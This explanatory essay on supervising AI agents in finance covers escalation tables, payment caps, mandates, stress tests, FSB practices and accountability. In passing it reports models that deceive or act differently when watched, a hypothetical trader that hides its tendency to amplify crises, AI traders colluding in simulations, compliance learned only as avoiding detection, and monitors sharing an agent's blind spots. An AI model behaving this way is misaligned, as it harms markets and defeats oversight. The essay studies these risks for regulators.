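The last column should contain the mistake that does less harm. Suppose a bank has promised to lend a customer $200m that the customer has not yet drawn, and the agent wants to cancel the promise. The duty officer will answer within half an hour. If the customer draws the money and fails, the bank will lose 40% of it, or $80m. Wrongly cancelling has a 5% chance of pushing a sound customer into failure, which would cost the bank $120m on its existing loans, so the average cost is $6m. Waiting is therefore cheaper unless the chance of the customer drawing the money and failing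 within that half-hour exceeds 7.5%. This calculation covers only the bank's own losses, and damage to the customer's other lenders would strengthen the case for waiting.

Doing nothing can be the riskier choice. A fund that must pay its lenders by 4pm could default if its agent stops selling at 3pm because nobody answers the phone, so the table allows sales to meet payments due. The selling limit is based on the market's *usual* trading volume so that it does not rise in a panic, as the selling program's target did in the 2010 flash crash.

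Emergency lending is the one case in which a large payment goes out if officials don't respond. That is acceptable only for banks they have already approved. A central bank shouldn't treat an unknown borrower as solvent just because no official responded.

### Limits on what an agent can do

If a firm runs many agents, a cap on each agent's payments may do little to limit the firm's total, so it also needs a cap on that. The payment system should enforce both caps, because an agent that has gone wrong may ignore a limit in its own instructions.

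Firms should distinguish between limits that stop an agent from acting and limits that force it to act. A transfer cap blocks further payments, while a stop-loss limit makes a fund sell an asset once its losses reach a set amount. If 40 funds set theirs at 5%, a 5% fall makes them all sell. Hall recommended stop-loss limits for trading models but warned that similar limits across firms could cause correlated selling. A regulator could ask firms where they set their limits and check whether many are close together.

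An agent that acts for a customer also needs verified authority. Business Quarter's report on the Bank of England's November assessment noted that firms will have to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what it was allowed to do. A customer could give the bank a digitally signed mandate, for example "up to $2m a day, to these three accounts, until 31 December". The bank would check each payment against the mandate, which the customer could cancel at any time. Breeden said consent to several transactions at once was one of the harder problems for regulators. She also warned that AI firms and payment systems might each develop their own methods, leaving agents unable to work across them.

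A mandate mainly prevents theft and misunderstanding. In a bank run, a company's agent might move the company's cash to its own account at another bank, as the mandate allows. The daily limit in the mandate would slow the run, but verifying the agent's identity would not.

Stress tests should look for sudden changes in an agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent buys £10m of bonds when prices fall by 2% but sells £200m when they fall by 2.1%. Tests at 1% and 2% would miss the sales, so the agent would seem to steady the market. Hall recommended scenarios designed to find a model's weaknesses, because neural networks may not respond smoothly. He also wanted firms to repeat the tests, since a model that keeps learning can overwrite what it learned earlier or change in response to other traders' models.

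### Objectives that include market stability

Limits restrain an agent but do not change its goal. Hall illustrated the problem with an imaginary trading model called Flo, which profits by predicting what other traders will do. Flo might learn that it makes the most money in unstable markets, and so start to amplify shocks. It could behave normally for years, because the opportunity would arise only in a crisis.

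Models that seek only profit can also learn to collude. Hall cited simulations by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji in which AI traders earned almost as much as a cartel without being told to cooperate. In markets with little random trading, they learned to trade cautiously unless prices suggested that another trader had stopped cooperating. This made prices less informative and the asset harder to trade. Hall later warned in a November 2026 speech, *Principals and Agents*, that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

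In 2024, Hall proposed, as one remedy, training models on the regulators' rule book. The AI company Anthropic had already trained a language model to judge and revise its own answers against written principles, and Hall was cautiously optimistic that trading models could learn rules in a similar way. Firms would have to repeat the training so that a model did not forget the rules. They would also have to check that compliance itself was one of the model's goals and that it had not merely learned to avoid getting caught.

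Training on the rule book could discourage manipulation, but honest selling in a falling market breaks no rule. Breeden also suggested that researchers explore whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. Suppose a fund would save £1m by selling today, but its sales would force other funds into sales that cost them £3m. An agent that counts only its own fund's profit would sell, but one that also counts half of the other funds' losses would hold, because £1.5m is more than the £1m saved.

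The fund is then £1m worse off than a rival whose agent ignores everyone else. Its investors might reasonably complain, and a pension fund's trustees have a legal duty to their own members. Somebody would also have to estimate the £3m during a panic and justify counting others' losses at half. A cap on sales is cruder, but a supervisor can check whether a firm has obeyed it. Until researchers have tested such objectives, authorities should treat them as an addition to caps.

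### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) is the most widely applicable guidance for firms. It sets out 12 practices for all types of financial institution. Four concern the whole organisation, including the board's role and clear responsibility for AI. Six cover individual uses of AI, from assessing risks and choosing a model to testing and human oversight. The other two deal with cyber risks and outside suppliers. The FSB expects more of large, closely connected firms and of firms that use AI in critical functions.

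The draft's approach to oversight is much the same as the decision table's. Reuters reported that it recommends limits on what agents can do and human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a set amount. It also suggests that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees" and adapt their staff controls to cover them. The comparison is useful for setting permissions, since a new employee wouldn't normally be able to send $50m alone, but less useful for discipline because an agent has no career that misconduct could damage.

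The FSB's advice reflects how little human review can achieve at scale, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. Using one AI system to check another could help, provided they fail in different ways. Suppose an agent makes one bad payment in every 1,000. A monitor that catches 90% of them reduces that to one in 10,000. If the monitor runs on the same model as the agent and shares its blind spots, it might catch only 20%, leaving one in 1,250.

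The FSB published the practices as a consultation draft on 10 June 2026 and accepted comments until 22 July. The final wording may differ, so boards should check which version is current. Neither version can bind firms, because FSB decisions create no legal rights or obligations. The FSB also states that it does not intend the practices as an international standard and that firms must still obey local law. Even so, the law firm Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) predicts that the practices will influence supervisors and advises firms to compare their own arrangements with them.

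The practices address financial institutions, which leaves a gap in preparing for runs. They don't cover a manufacturer whose AI agent moves $500m out of a bank. The bank can impose limits through the customer's mandate, but the manufacturer sets its agent's goals.

### Who is accountable when an agent acts

The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reported that Breeden compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching. It added that, for regulators, a human must be responsible for the model.

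British law already makes named senior managers responsible for parts of a bank, and regulators can penalise a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. Managers remain responsible when the bank uses an outside supplier. When TSB, a British bank, moved to a new computer system in 2018, up to 1.9 million customers lost access to their accounts. The Bank of England's supervisory arm later fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620, partly because he had not made sure the supplier was ready. AI could lead to similar cases, since 81% of firms in the British survey relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances about safety, according to 凤凰网.

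Firms often explain a complex model with a simpler one that behaves in roughly the same way. Under Hall's demanding standard, the manager is responsible if the complex model does something the simple one would not have done, because the manager chose the complex model. To show what went wrong, a firm would need to record the agent's instructions, the data it received, the limits in force and the name of the person who approved them.

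Responsibility is less clear when the agent belongs to a customer. British banks must generally refund payments that a customer did not authorise. But a customer who lets an agent manage her savings has authorised it to act for her, even if she never agreed to the particular payment that went wrong. The customer, the bank and the agent's supplier could each blame another. Business Quarter reported that the Financial Policy Committee regards liability and compensation in such cases as unresolved. Breeden said in June that the British Treasury planned to consult on how the rules should treat payments by AI agents.

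An authority that automates lending should name one official to answer for the list of approved banks, another for the collateral values and a third for the decision not to block a loan. Otherwise, each official could tell Parliament that the software made the loan.

In some crises no individual will be at fault. The Financial Policy Committee warned that AI agents could make money move faster even when each works as its owner intended. If 200 companies' agents lawfully withdraw their deposits in the same ten minutes, punishing a manager at any one of them would be unfair and would not prevent a repeat. Only an authority can set limits for all 200 companies, so the authority should explain why those limits were too loose.
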